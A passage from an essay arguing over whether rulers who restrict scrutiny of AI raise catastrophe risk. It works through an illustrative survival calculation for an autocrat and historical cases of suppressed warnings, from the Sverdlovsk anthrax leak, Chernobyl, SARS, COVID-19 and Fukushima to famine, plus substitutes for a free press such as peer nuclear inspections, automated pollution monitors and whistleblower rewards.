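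As an invented example, suppose that the leader takes 60% of the regime's income and his rivals take 40%, and that each share is worth 20% more while the regime stays united. If the leader discloses nothing, there is no risk of revolt. His rivals get 0.48 by staying loyal and 0.60 by taking his place, so they remove him. Now suppose that he discloses enough to create a 6.25% risk of revolt, and that a coup would quadruple that risk to 25%. Loyalty is then worth 0.48 × 0.9375, or 0.45, and a coup is worth 0.60 × 0.75, which is also 0.45. This is the least he can disclose to leave his rivals with nothing to gain from a coup.

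If a coup would only double the risk of revolt, the leader has to accept a 16.7% risk to get the same protection. A leader whose removal would probably bring down the whole regime can therefore be more secretive, because his colleagues already have good reason to keep him.

The evidence fits this account but is only correlational. A one-standard-deviation increase in economic transparency was associated with a 35 to 40% lower risk of a coup, but the margin of error was wide (3% to 58% in one set of tests). For some new leaders, the estimated risk of a coup in the first year was about 3.25% in a very secretive autocracy and 1.75% in a very transparent one. Long-serving leaders and those who rule through personal loyalty disclosed the least. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita similarly found in *Political Life Cycles* that freedoms shrink the longer a leader stays in power.

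An insecure new ruler may have more to gain from openness than one who has been in office for 20 years. It is less clear whether AI scrutiny would protect him. Economic figures and news about the ruler help people judge him, but an audit of a private company's model does so only if people hold him responsible for the company.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below illustrate the trade-off between catastrophe and revolution. They are invented, except for the political cost of 15%, the lower end of the 2005 estimate.

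Suppose an AI catastrophe that would remove a ruler from power has a 2% chance of happening each year, and independent scrutiny would cut this to 1%. Without scrutiny, he has a 95% chance of staying in power for the year if there is no catastrophe, so his overall chance is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%. If scrutiny lowers that 95% chance by 15%, to 80.75%, his overall chance falls to 0.99 × 0.8075, or 79.9%. A ruler who cares only about staying in power would therefore refuse scrutiny, even though it halves the risk of catastrophe.

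He accepts only if the proportional cut in his political survival, *c*, is small enough:

*c* < (*r*₀ − *r*₁) / (1 − *r*₁)

Here *r*₀ is the yearly risk of catastrophe without scrutiny and *r*₁ is the risk with it. The 95% cancels, so the limit is the same for secure and insecure rulers. When the risks are small, the limit roughly equals the reduction in risk.

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of keeping power without scrutiny | Chance with scrutiny, if political survival falls by 15% | Largest cut the ruler would accept |
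|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, cut to 1% | 93.1% | 79.9% | About 1% |
| 20%, cut to 10% | 76.0% | 72.7% | About 11% |

If scrutiny brings a political loss of 15%, the ruler refuses it even when the yearly risk of catastrophe is 20%. If scrutiny always halves the risk, he accepts it only once the risk reaches about 26% a year.

This ruler treats a catastrophe and a revolution as equally bad, which makes little sense if the catastrophe would kill him and the revolution would only force him into exile. But in the first case, with risks of 2% and 1%, he would accept scrutiny only if he considered the catastrophe at least about 14 times as bad as losing power. He has even less reason to accept it if he thinks he could survive a catastrophe and blame it on foreigners, or if the danger comes mainly from AI built in other countries.

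The ruler's subjects would choose differently. If scrutiny cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, it cuts the risk over ten years from 18% to just under 10%. By restricting scrutiny, the ruler avoids a political danger that many of his subjects might welcome, while they bear most of the added risk of catastrophe.

The decision is closer if scrutiny is less of a threat to the ruler's position. Suppose that it increases his 5% risk of removal by 20 to 30%, the effect that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated for a large rise in protest. His chance of staying in power then falls by between 1.1% and 1.6%, just over the limit of about 1%. He would still refuse, but he could change his mind if the danger from AI were slightly greater or the scrutiny were less public.

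Protection from coups could also change a ruler's decision. Suppose scrutiny lowered a new ruler's yearly coup risk from 3.25% to 1.75%, as greater economic transparency might. He could then accept scrutiny even if it cut his chance of surviving all other political threats by up to 2.5%. The reduction in coup risk would matter more to him than the reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that, for leaders who depend on a very large coalition, press freedom had no significant effect on protest, and protest had no significant effect on the risk of removal. By that measure, scrutiny adds almost nothing to an elected leader's risk of removal, so even a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe is reason enough to allow it. Such a leader may still lose votes over an embarrassing report, or donations from a company that dislikes it.

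A real ruler does not know any of these numbers. He can observe protests and count the autocrats who have fallen, but he cannot estimate the danger from AI without the outside experts he is thinking of silencing. If his AI companies tell him that the yearly risk is 0.1%, he will see hardly any benefit in scrutiny, even if the true figure is 20%.

### Anti-nuclear movements in the Soviet Union

Fear of a dangerous technology helped opponents of the Soviet dictatorship to organise in the late 1980s. *Eco-Nationalism* (1996), by the political scientist Jane Dawson, describes how this happened and compares campaigns against nuclear power in Russia, Lithuania, Ukraine, Armenia, Tatarstan and Crimea. Dawson observed local movements and interviewed activists.

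The campaigns grew after the Chernobyl accident, as Gorbachev relaxed censorship and allowed people to form independent groups. Openly demanding independence from Moscow was still dangerous, but the authorities increasingly tolerated complaints about reactors. Dawson argues that in several republics the anti-nuclear cause was largely a substitute for nationalism. Moscow had planned and controlled the power stations, so people could object to a reactor and to Soviet rule at the same time.

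The link was clearest in Lithuania, where the Ignalina nuclear plant had reactors of the same basic type as Chernobyl's. In September 1988, thousands of people formed a human ring around the plant. Sąjūdis, a reform movement founded that June, helped organise the protest. The authorities stopped work on a third reactor. Sąjūdis went on to win the elections of early 1990, and in March Lithuania became the first Soviet republic to declare independence.

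In October 1987, demonstrators in Armenia marched against a chemical factory and the Medzamor nuclear plant. By February 1988, far larger crowds were demanding that Moscow transfer Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region, from Azerbaijan to Armenia.

Some of Dawson's best evidence that nationalism mattered more than reactor safety comes from the period after independence, when the movements quickly lost support. Lithuania kept running Ignalina, Ukraine in 1993 lifted a ban on new reactors that its parliament had imposed three years earlier, and Armenia restarted a reactor at Medzamor in 1995. The new states' desperate shortage of energy could also explain this. People who had sincerely feared a reactor might still have preferred it to a winter without heating.

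Safety campaigns were less likely to spill over into wider politics where people had no national grievance against Moscow. In most of Russia, campaigns against nuclear plants kept to local demands and did not become a movement for independence. A safety dispute seems to help a ruler's opponents most when it gives people a safer way to express anger they already feel. Disputes about AI could help opponents this way in a region where a distant government uses AI to police a minority, but probably not in a city where residents are only worried about a chatbot.

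The case doesn't isolate the effect of reactor safety, because Gorbachev had loosened many controls at once and Lithuanians were also organising over the Soviet annexation of their country in 1940. It also doesn't measure how much quieter scrutiny would have harmed the government politically, since the government could have hired better inspectors without letting anyone march.

Gorbachev experienced both effects of openness. The protests that defeated the coup of August 1991 returned him to office, but the crowds in Moscow had rallied around Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia and by then his main rival. The republics kept breaking away, and when Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president on 25 December, the country had almost ceased to exist.

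## What happened when warnings about other dangers were suppressed?

A ruler's motive for restricting scrutiny matters to AI safety only if the restrictions make disasters more likely or more deadly. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe that could test this, but germ weapons, nuclear reactors and epidemics have. In each case below, some people knew about the danger in time to act, but others who needed the information did not have it.

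### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but the source was Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers there had complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. Someone then removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and spores escaped while the machines ran for several hours.

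Senior officers learned of the accident but did not tell city officials. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that Boris Yeltsin, who then ran the region for the Communist Party, came to believe that the KGB and the military had lied to him. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who studied the outbreak for more than a decade, is sure that the lie began at the laboratory, whose commander had good reason not to tell Moscow what he had done. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson also recalls a Soviet diplomat who had to report the laboratory's location under an arms control agreement. The diplomat could not get the coordinates from his defence ministry, so he asked Meselson for them.

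The laboratory did not promptly warn the city's doctors. The spores escaped on 2 April, but doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April, and at least 21 people had died by the end of that day. Medical teams then gave antibiotics to patients' households and burned uninspected meat, although people who had lived or worked downwind of the laboratory were at greatest risk. Spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, and antibiotics usually prevent the disease if people take them before they fall ill. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 66 deaths. At least 23 of these people fell ill on 13 April or later, so a prompt warning could have saved many of them.

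The KGB confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue from 42 victims, as The Independent reported. A Russian-language newspaper in West Germany published the first rumours of an accident in October 1979, and American intelligence agencies soon suspected the laboratory. Meselson, whom the CIA had consulted, thought the Soviet explanation that meat had caused the outbreak was plausible, partly because new cases had continued for six weeks, whereas anthrax, according to textbooks, appeared within a week of exposure. The Soviet Union refused to let him visit the city, and in 1988 he still called the explanation "completely plausible".

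Meselson reached Sverdlovsk with a team in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. His wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, led interviews with victims' families to find out where each victim had been in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients the team could place on a map, 60 had lived or worked in a strip about four kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Airport weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction for most of 2 April and seldom did again that month.

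Meselson was an independent expert, but he was wrong for as long as his information came from Soviet officials, and he corrected his view only after he gained access to Sverdlovsk. METR nearly had the same experience at OpenAI, where its first transcripts contained only a minority of the evidence.

Sverdlovsk is weaker evidence about how rulers behave when they fear their own citizens. The Soviet biological weapons programme violated a 1972 treaty, so the military had to hide it from foreign governments regardless of what ordinary Russians thought. Democracies also keep weapons laboratories secret.

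### The shutdown rods at Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 had a serious flaw in the rods that were supposed to shut it down. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons to slow the nuclear reaction. A length of graphite hung below this section, with water beneath it. When operators lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of its channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower part of the reactor sped up before the absorbing section could slow it down. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

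The danger was greatest when operators had raised nearly all the rods. Soviet investigators later calculated that, with the equivalent of only seven rods left in the reactor, an emergency shutdown would have increased the reaction for the first eight seconds. The rules required at least 15, but the manual described this minimum as a way to keep power evenly distributed. Operators did not know that the emergency system depended on it.

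The reactor's designers did know about the flaw. Engineers had found it in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina, the Lithuanian plant that protesters later surrounded, and the other the Chernobyl reactor that exploded. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency known as INSAG-7, the chief design engineer told every plant with reactors of this type about the effect and said he would restrict how many rods operators could fully raise. He never imposed the restriction or corrected the design, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. Chernobyl's staff also knew nothing about the causes of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad, which had pointed to other weaknesses in the design.

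In August 1986, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the Chernobyl disaster by breaking rules. They did not mention the flaw in the reactor's control rods. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group found their account plausible and largely repeated it. Some foreign analysts then had trouble reproducing the explosion in their calculations and proposed the rods as the missing cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. By 1992 the advisory group had concluded that several of the supposed violations had not broken any rules, though it still thought the operators had acted very unwisely.

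INSAG-7 states that independent technical review would "surely" have revealed the design faults and gone a long way towards preventing the Chernobyl accident. But Soviet engineers had already revealed the fault in the control rods. They lacked a regulator with the power to close the plants until the designer fixed it. Such a regulator needs technical staff and government backing, but it may not need press coverage.

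### Two epidemics in China

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a deadly disease caused by a new coronavirus, began to spread in southern China in November 2002. A 1996 rule made the most serious infectious diseases state secrets from the first case until the government announced them, according to ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS*. In March 2003, staff at a military hospital in Beijing were briefed about the virus and ordered to say nothing, in case the news overshadowed an annual political gathering. One of them was Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old surgeon whom Feng (2023) profiles in *Doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS outbreak dies at 91*.

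On 3 April the health minister said that Beijing had seen only 12 cases. Jiang knew that dozens of patients were in the city's hospitals. The next day he faxed a signed statement to the main state broadcaster and a television station in Hong Kong, but neither replied. The statement reached Susan Jakes, a Beijing correspondent for *Time* magazine, on 8 April. Jiang relied on a free foreign press to make his warning public. In *My Meeting With Jiang Yanyong*, Jakes credits him with making it possible for other doctors and officials to tell the truth. The health minister and Beijing's mayor lost their jobs, and the ministry began to publish daily figures on 21 April, according to China Media Project. SARS infected more than 5,300 people in China and killed 349, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004).

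Chinese officials first treated Jiang as a hero. China Digital Times reports that they later imprisoned him after he wrote an open letter calling for a reassessment of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and massacre, and kept him under surveillance until he died in 2023. In the party's view, his warning about a disease had spilled over into politics, because he used the public trust it earned him to challenge the party on one of its most sensitive subjects.

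China's leaders responded to SARS by introducing a computer system in 2004 that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to national health authorities. South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* (2020) reports that in March 2019 the head of China's disease control centre said an epidemic like SARS would not happen again. That July, more than 8,200 officials joined an online drill that required them to trace the contacts of a feverish traveller. One of its designers was Feng Zijian, a senior disease control official, according to a New York Times article in the NZ Herald.

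That December, doctors in Wuhan began to see clusters of patients with an unexplained pneumonia, later named COVID-19. Hospitals deferred to local health officials instead of using the early warning system as intended, and the officials withheld cases from Beijing because they did not want to share bad news, according to a copy of the New York Times investigation on Energy Bulletin. Doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital were told not to report any case without their supervisors' approval, and to tell the public nothing, according to a leaked hospital document quoted in Hot Air's *Why did China's multimillion-dollar virus early warning system fail?* (2020). Feng Zijian himself later conceded that the system was "not activated that expeditiously", as quoted by Good Authority.

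Li Wenliang was an eye doctor at the same hospital. On 30 December he warned former classmates in a private chat group that several patients seemed to have SARS. On 3 January the police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. He caught the virus from a patient and died on 7 February. Many Chinese internet users responded by demanding freedom of speech, and censors deleted their posts. The police withdrew the reprimand in March, after a central government inquiry.

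The computer system was meant to give rulers the information they needed from a free press without allowing one. It failed because doctors who used it still had to deal with local officials who did not want the reports sent. Huang finds in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* that local leaders played a larger part in the failure than they had in 2003. But national leaders also withheld information. The Associated Press reported that the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials on 14 January that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. The public did not learn for another six days that the virus was spreading between people.

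Such delays are harmful because an epidemic keeps growing. In a 2020 paper in Nature, Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had brought in its restrictions a week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had done so three weeks earlier. These are model estimates, and they show the effect of an earlier warning only if officials would have acted on it. Many democracies had several weeks' notice from Wuhan and still responded late.

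### Fukushima

Japan had free elections, a free press and some of the world's best earthquake scientists when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had a long history of hiding problems there.

In 1989 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who worked for General Electric, found a crack in equipment at one of the plant's reactors. He later said he had to edit the crack out of the inspection video at TEPCO's request. In 2000, after General Electric had laid him off, he wrote to Japan's industry ministry, which both regulated and promoted nuclear power. Officials passed his name to TEPCO and took two years to complete their investigation. In August 2002 the regulator announced that TEPCO appeared to have falsified records in 29 cases.

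Publicity quickly led TEPCO's president and chairman to resign, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection. In 2004 Japan passed a law to protect whistleblowers. These reforms targeted cracks, false records and reprisals, but none made the plant safer from a tsunami.

In 2002 a Japanese government panel published a warning that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, with a probability of about 20% over 30 years. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used the warning to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. Managers asked for further research instead of building defences. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of roughly that height hit the plant.

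Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident, chaired by the scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,000 people and held nearly all its hearings in public. Its report of July 2012 called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. Regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power to the plant, but had not made TEPCO act. They had also learned how American plants prepared to cool their reactors if terrorists destroyed the normal equipment. The inquiry thought the accident might have been prevented if regulators had told TEPCO about these measures and the company had adopted them.

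Japanese courts have been more sympathetic to TEPCO's managers than the inquiry was. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives, after lower courts had doubted that the 2002 warning was reliable enough to oblige the executives to shut the plant down. The courts and the inquiry were answering different questions, because a warning that is too uncertain for a criminal conviction can still justify precautions such as waterproofing a generator.

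### Did secrecy cause the harm?

| Danger | Who knew early | Who did not | Time from discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk | Laboratory staff | Doctors and residents | 13 years |
| Faulty rods at Chernobyl | Designers and, in part, plant managers | Control-room operators | About 4 years |
| SARS in Beijing | Health officials and hospital staff | The public | Weeks |
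| COVID-19 spreading between people | Some doctors and officials in Wuhan | The public and, at first, national leaders | About 3 weeks |
| Falsified inspections at Fukushima | TEPCO and some inspectors | The regulator until 2000, then the public | 13 years |
| TEPCO's tsunami estimate | TEPCO's managers | The regulator and the public | About 3 years |

TEPCO hid its false records for as long as the Soviet Union hid the source of the anthrax, so political freedom does not guarantee quick disclosure.

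Secrecy did the most damage when the harm was still spreading. It gave both viruses time to reach more people, though it started neither epidemic, and at Sverdlovsk it deprived people of treatment after the leak. Secrecy mattered less at the two nuclear plants, because the people best able to fix Chernobyl's control rods or protect Fukushima's generators already knew enough to act. No regulator forced them to, either in the Soviet dictatorship or in democratic Japan.

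The main difference was in what critics risked and what happened afterwards. Japanese seismologists could publish unwelcome forecasts without police intervention, whereas Li could not even warn his classmates without it. Japan's parliament also held a public inquiry within 16 months of the accident and replaced the regulator that had failed. But an inquiry after a disaster can help only the survivors, and Japan could have made the same reforms after the 2002 scandal.

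These cases are a poor sample because people remember them for ending badly. Historians rarely write about suppressed warnings that turned out to be false, or about faults that plant managers fixed without telling anyone. A list of disasters also omits the safety successes of autocracies.

Dhawan and colleagues list 70 laboratory accidents between 1901 and 2024 that reportedly released pathogens. They examine seven incidents or groups of incidents for warning signs, which include delayed or misleading official statements. They found the most signs in an American case from 1955, when Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, sold polio vaccine that contained live virus. The vaccine caused severe paralysis in 164 people and killed 10. Officials withdrew it within about two weeks, but a report that linked another American company, Wyeth, to 37 cases of polio remained confidential.

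Dhawan and colleagues chose the seven because researchers had already published detailed evidence about them. This creates the opposite bias, because the most successful cover-ups leave no evidence to publish. If the Soviet Union had survived and the two pathologists had surrendered their samples, Sverdlovsk might still be on record as an outbreak of food poisoning. A count of known accidents would therefore make secretive countries look safer than they are.

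### Famine and the free press

Famine provides the closest thing to a systematic test. The economist Amartya Sen has argued since the early 1980s that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that faces elections and an opposition cannot safely ignore them. India's last great famine was in 1943, under British rule. China had one between 1958 and 1961 that killed tens of millions of people. Chinese local officials exaggerated their harvests, much as officials in Wuhan later concealed infections, and no newspaper was free to correct them. According to Sen, the national authorities at one point believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

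The claim depends partly on what counts as a substantial famine. The political scientist Olivier Rubin has challenged it by citing food crises in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, all of which happened under elected governments. Sen himself stresses that India's democracy has done much less about everyday malnutrition than about famine. Malnutrition kills people steadily and seldom gets prominent news coverage.

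The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested the mechanism in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), using data on 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. They measured how much extra food each state government distributed when harvests fell, and how much it spent on relief after floods and other disasters. When food production fell by 10%, a state with average newspaper circulation distributed about 1% more food, and a state with higher circulation than three-quarters of the others distributed about 2.3% more. Newspapers in regional languages accounted for the effect, probably because they carry more local news than those in English and Hindi, which made little difference. Richer states were not clearly more responsive than poorer ones.

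All the states belonged to one democracy, so differences between political systems cannot explain the result. For the same reason, the result is limited as evidence about autocracies. Besley and Burgess measured how many newspapers people bought, not how freely journalists could write, and states with many newspaper readers may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

Famine is also unusually well suited to this kind of pressure. It develops over months, anyone can recognise it, and many of its victims can vote. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A government can therefore respond well to every drought and still fail to prepare for a tsunami, if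 it has never seen one. An AI system that wrongly cuts off thousands of families' benefits is more like a drought, because the harm is visible and the victims can complain. The first AI catastrophe would be more like the tsunami, because no government would have seen one before.

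## Can a government get safety information without political freedom?

The strongest reply to the argument that AI safety depends on political freedom is that a government can collect technical information while stopping its opponents from organising. A ruler who wants to know whether a reactor is safe needs a competent, honest inspector, but may not need newspapers, opposition parties or a right to demonstrate. Some of the history supports this reply, since a stronger regulator could have fixed Chernobyl's control rods without help from the press. The failure of the hospital reporting system in Wuhan counts against it.

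Governments and industries have tried at least four substitutes for open scrutiny. Engineers inspect one another's plants in private, automatic instruments replace measurements by officials, citizens and employees complain through approved channels, and foreign experts carry out inspections.

### Private grades for nuclear plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential inquiry told the power companies to set and police their own standards, on top of whatever the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required. That December they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described in its 2011 report how INPO's inspections worked.

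About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies just for that inspection. They spent two weeks on the plant's data and two weeks on site, then wrote a report for the company's chief executive and the site's managers. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

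The executives cared about these grades because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The industry's mutual insurer also charged less for sites with the best grades, and would have considered dropping any company that left INPO.

INPO showed its power at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, but only after a regulator with legal powers stepped in. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on duty, and the owner's responses did not satisfy them. Peer pressure alone had failed for more than two years when the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

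American plants have become much safer since INPO began. By 2011 they had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and their rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island. But *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, describing INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

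Other industries have policed themselves badly. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while lobbying against regulation, and an industry representative told the National Commission that the standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2008, American regulators let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which ended in the financial crisis. The National Commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it.

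Secrecy can keep safety information from the public even when a regulator is present. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the arrangement in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports on their plants, but could not keep them or use them as a basis for regulatory action. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety warning because INPO had already sent the companies a private one. One of these cases involved relief valves that three plants had set incorrectly. People who lived near the plants may not have learned about the problems. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its warnings even when INPO had already warned the companies.

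Confidential review can operate in autocracies too. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded in Moscow in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, organises similar reviews and has Russian and Chinese members. But a company in an autocracy may not have the same reason to act on a bad review. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports an argument that American nuclear companies police one another partly because they constantly face the threat of stricter regulation. That threat is credible because voters turned against nuclear power after Three Mile Island. A ruler could make the same threat, but only if he were willing to close a plant his economy needs.

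INPO's position is weakening in the United States as well. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The NRC also plans fewer inspections, which Nieh has justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If both trends continue, some new reactors will get less scrutiny from industry peers and from the government.

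### China's air pollution monitors

Since 2005, China's central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets, which gives them a reason to falsify their readings. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) studied the daily figures that cities reported from 2001 to 2010 for PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if pollution stayed below a set limit. In about half the cities, the readings showed a suspicious break at that limit, much like the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

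The central government responded by installing monitors that sent their readings to Beijing automatically. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, measured the effect by comparing reported pollution just before and just after the switch. Actual pollution should not change suddenly on the day a city connects a new monitor, so a jump in the readings suggests that the earlier ones were too low. Cities switched on different days, so the weather or a national policy is unlikely to have caused the jumps.

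Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. According to the American Economic Association's summary, readings rose in more than 70% of cities, so the cheating was widespread. The average city's figure rose by 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre.

This is some of the best evidence that a ruler can get honest data without freeing the press. However, part of the benefit came from publication. Greenstone and colleagues found that people searched online for face masks and air filters more often once the readings became accurate. They could not have responded this way if only the central government had seen the readings.

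Some local officials then manipulated the readings by spraying water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the environment ministry transferred nearly 1,500 stations from the cities to six private firms. The ministry chose and paid the firms itself, which should have removed the conflict of interest that had corrupted Gujarat's auditors.

Fisman, Wang and Ye (*Strategic Capture of Monitors*, 2026) found that cities created a new conflict of interest by awarding other contracts to the firms that ran their air monitors. The probability that a city had awarded such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from a base of 12.5%. Once a city had signed one, its monitors showed cleaner air, but satellite readings did not change. The researchers roughly estimate that collusion cancelled 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit in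 these cities. Only cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted behaved this way.

The false readings also protected polluters. Officials took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a monitor, where the largest polluters tended to be, and more against smaller firms farther away.

Fisman and colleagues uncovered the collusion by combining satellite data with a public database of government contracts. In 2024 the authorities restricted the public to contracts from the most recent three years. The central government can still consult the older records, but independent researchers without their own copies can no longer use them to check what happened in 2016.

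### Citizens' complaints and rewards for informers

Monitors can show that a factory is breaking the rules, but somebody still has to make it stop. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, ran a nationwide experiment in China to find out whether complaints help. When a firm violated pollution standards, the regulator received a public complaint on social media, a private complaint, or no complaint, depending on the group to which the firm had been randomly assigned.

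Stanford SCCEI's *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?* reports that public complaints substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private ones led to only modest improvements. When the researchers added "likes" and "shares" to some of the posts, regulators became 40% more likely to reply in writing and 65% more likely to investigate on site. Pollution at firms in the control group did not rise to offset the reductions.

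Supporters of the reply can point out that all this happened in a dictatorship, through what the 2035 Initiative calls "officially sanctioned channels". But private and public complaints both told regulators about violations, and the public ones added pressure because regulators knew that other people could see them. Buntaine and colleagues suggest that public complaints shifted regulators' attention from economic growth to preventing unrest over pollution. They apparently worked because officials feared the kind of organising that censorship is meant to prevent.

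China also pays people to report dangers at work. Liu's *China mulls cash rewards for whistle-blowers who report safety violations* (2020) reports that under a draft rule, informers could receive 3,000 to 300,000 yuan (about $420 to $42,000), plus a special reward if the tip directly prevented an accident. Hou's *Whistleblowers to get better rewards* (2020) adds that the government planned to improve protection for informers. China Daily's *Rewards for safety risk tipoffs increased* (2021) reports that Shandong province offered up to 500,000 yuan for exposing an accident that someone had concealed or reported late. According to the law firm CMS, a 2025 notice offers rewards to insiders who report unsafe drugs and medical devices. Under the Work Safety Law, as amended in 2021, employers may not dismiss workers or cut their pay for reporting safety problems.

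Under the written rules, a Chinese miner who reports a dangerous shaft is better off than the San Francisco engineer who reported a dangerous but lawful AI test. Unlike the engineer, the miner does not have to show that 50 people might die, and he may receive a reward worth several years' wages.

The state-run Global Times reported that the authorities received more than 210,000 tips about workplace safety in 2022 and confirmed over 130,000 of them. One tip exposed local officials' cover-up of a flood that had killed 14 people at an iron mine in Tangshan. These figures come from the government, and outsiders cannot find out how many of the other 80,000 tips were true. Informers also risk reporting a cover-up to the people responsible for it. Liu cites legal experts who thought the system would fail without strong protection for informers.

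### Foreign inspectors

A foreign inspector's career does not depend on the local governor, and he can publish in his own country what he could not publish in the country he inspects. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose members include Russia and China, each country writes a report on its own plants, and the others question it at a meeting in Vienna. *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has more than 200 pages and includes a section by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Countries can also invite teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency to review a plant or a regulator.

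Neither kind of review can force a country to close an unsafe reactor. A government that describes its own plants can also leave out the worst faults, as Soviet experts did in Vienna after Chernobyl.

Civil aviation gives foreign inspectors more power. Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards. Airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States. The European Union bans airlines it considers unsafe. A ruler who ignores these judgements loses business and prestige, even if his citizens cannot criticise him.

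China has done well under this system. Its airlines had a series of fatal crashes in the 1990s but improved quickly with American training and advice, and they had no fatal crashes between August 2010 and March 2022. Foreign pressure was probably not the only cause, since modern aircraft also made flying safer elsewhere, but China's record shows that an autocracy can run a very safe industry.

China's run without a major airline crash ended when a China Eastern jet dived into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. American investigators helped recover data from the flight recorders. Three years later, the Chinese authorities had still not published a final report on the cause. Officials may have learned everything they needed from the data, but passengers and foreign airlines had to take this on trust.

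### Which criticism do censors allow?

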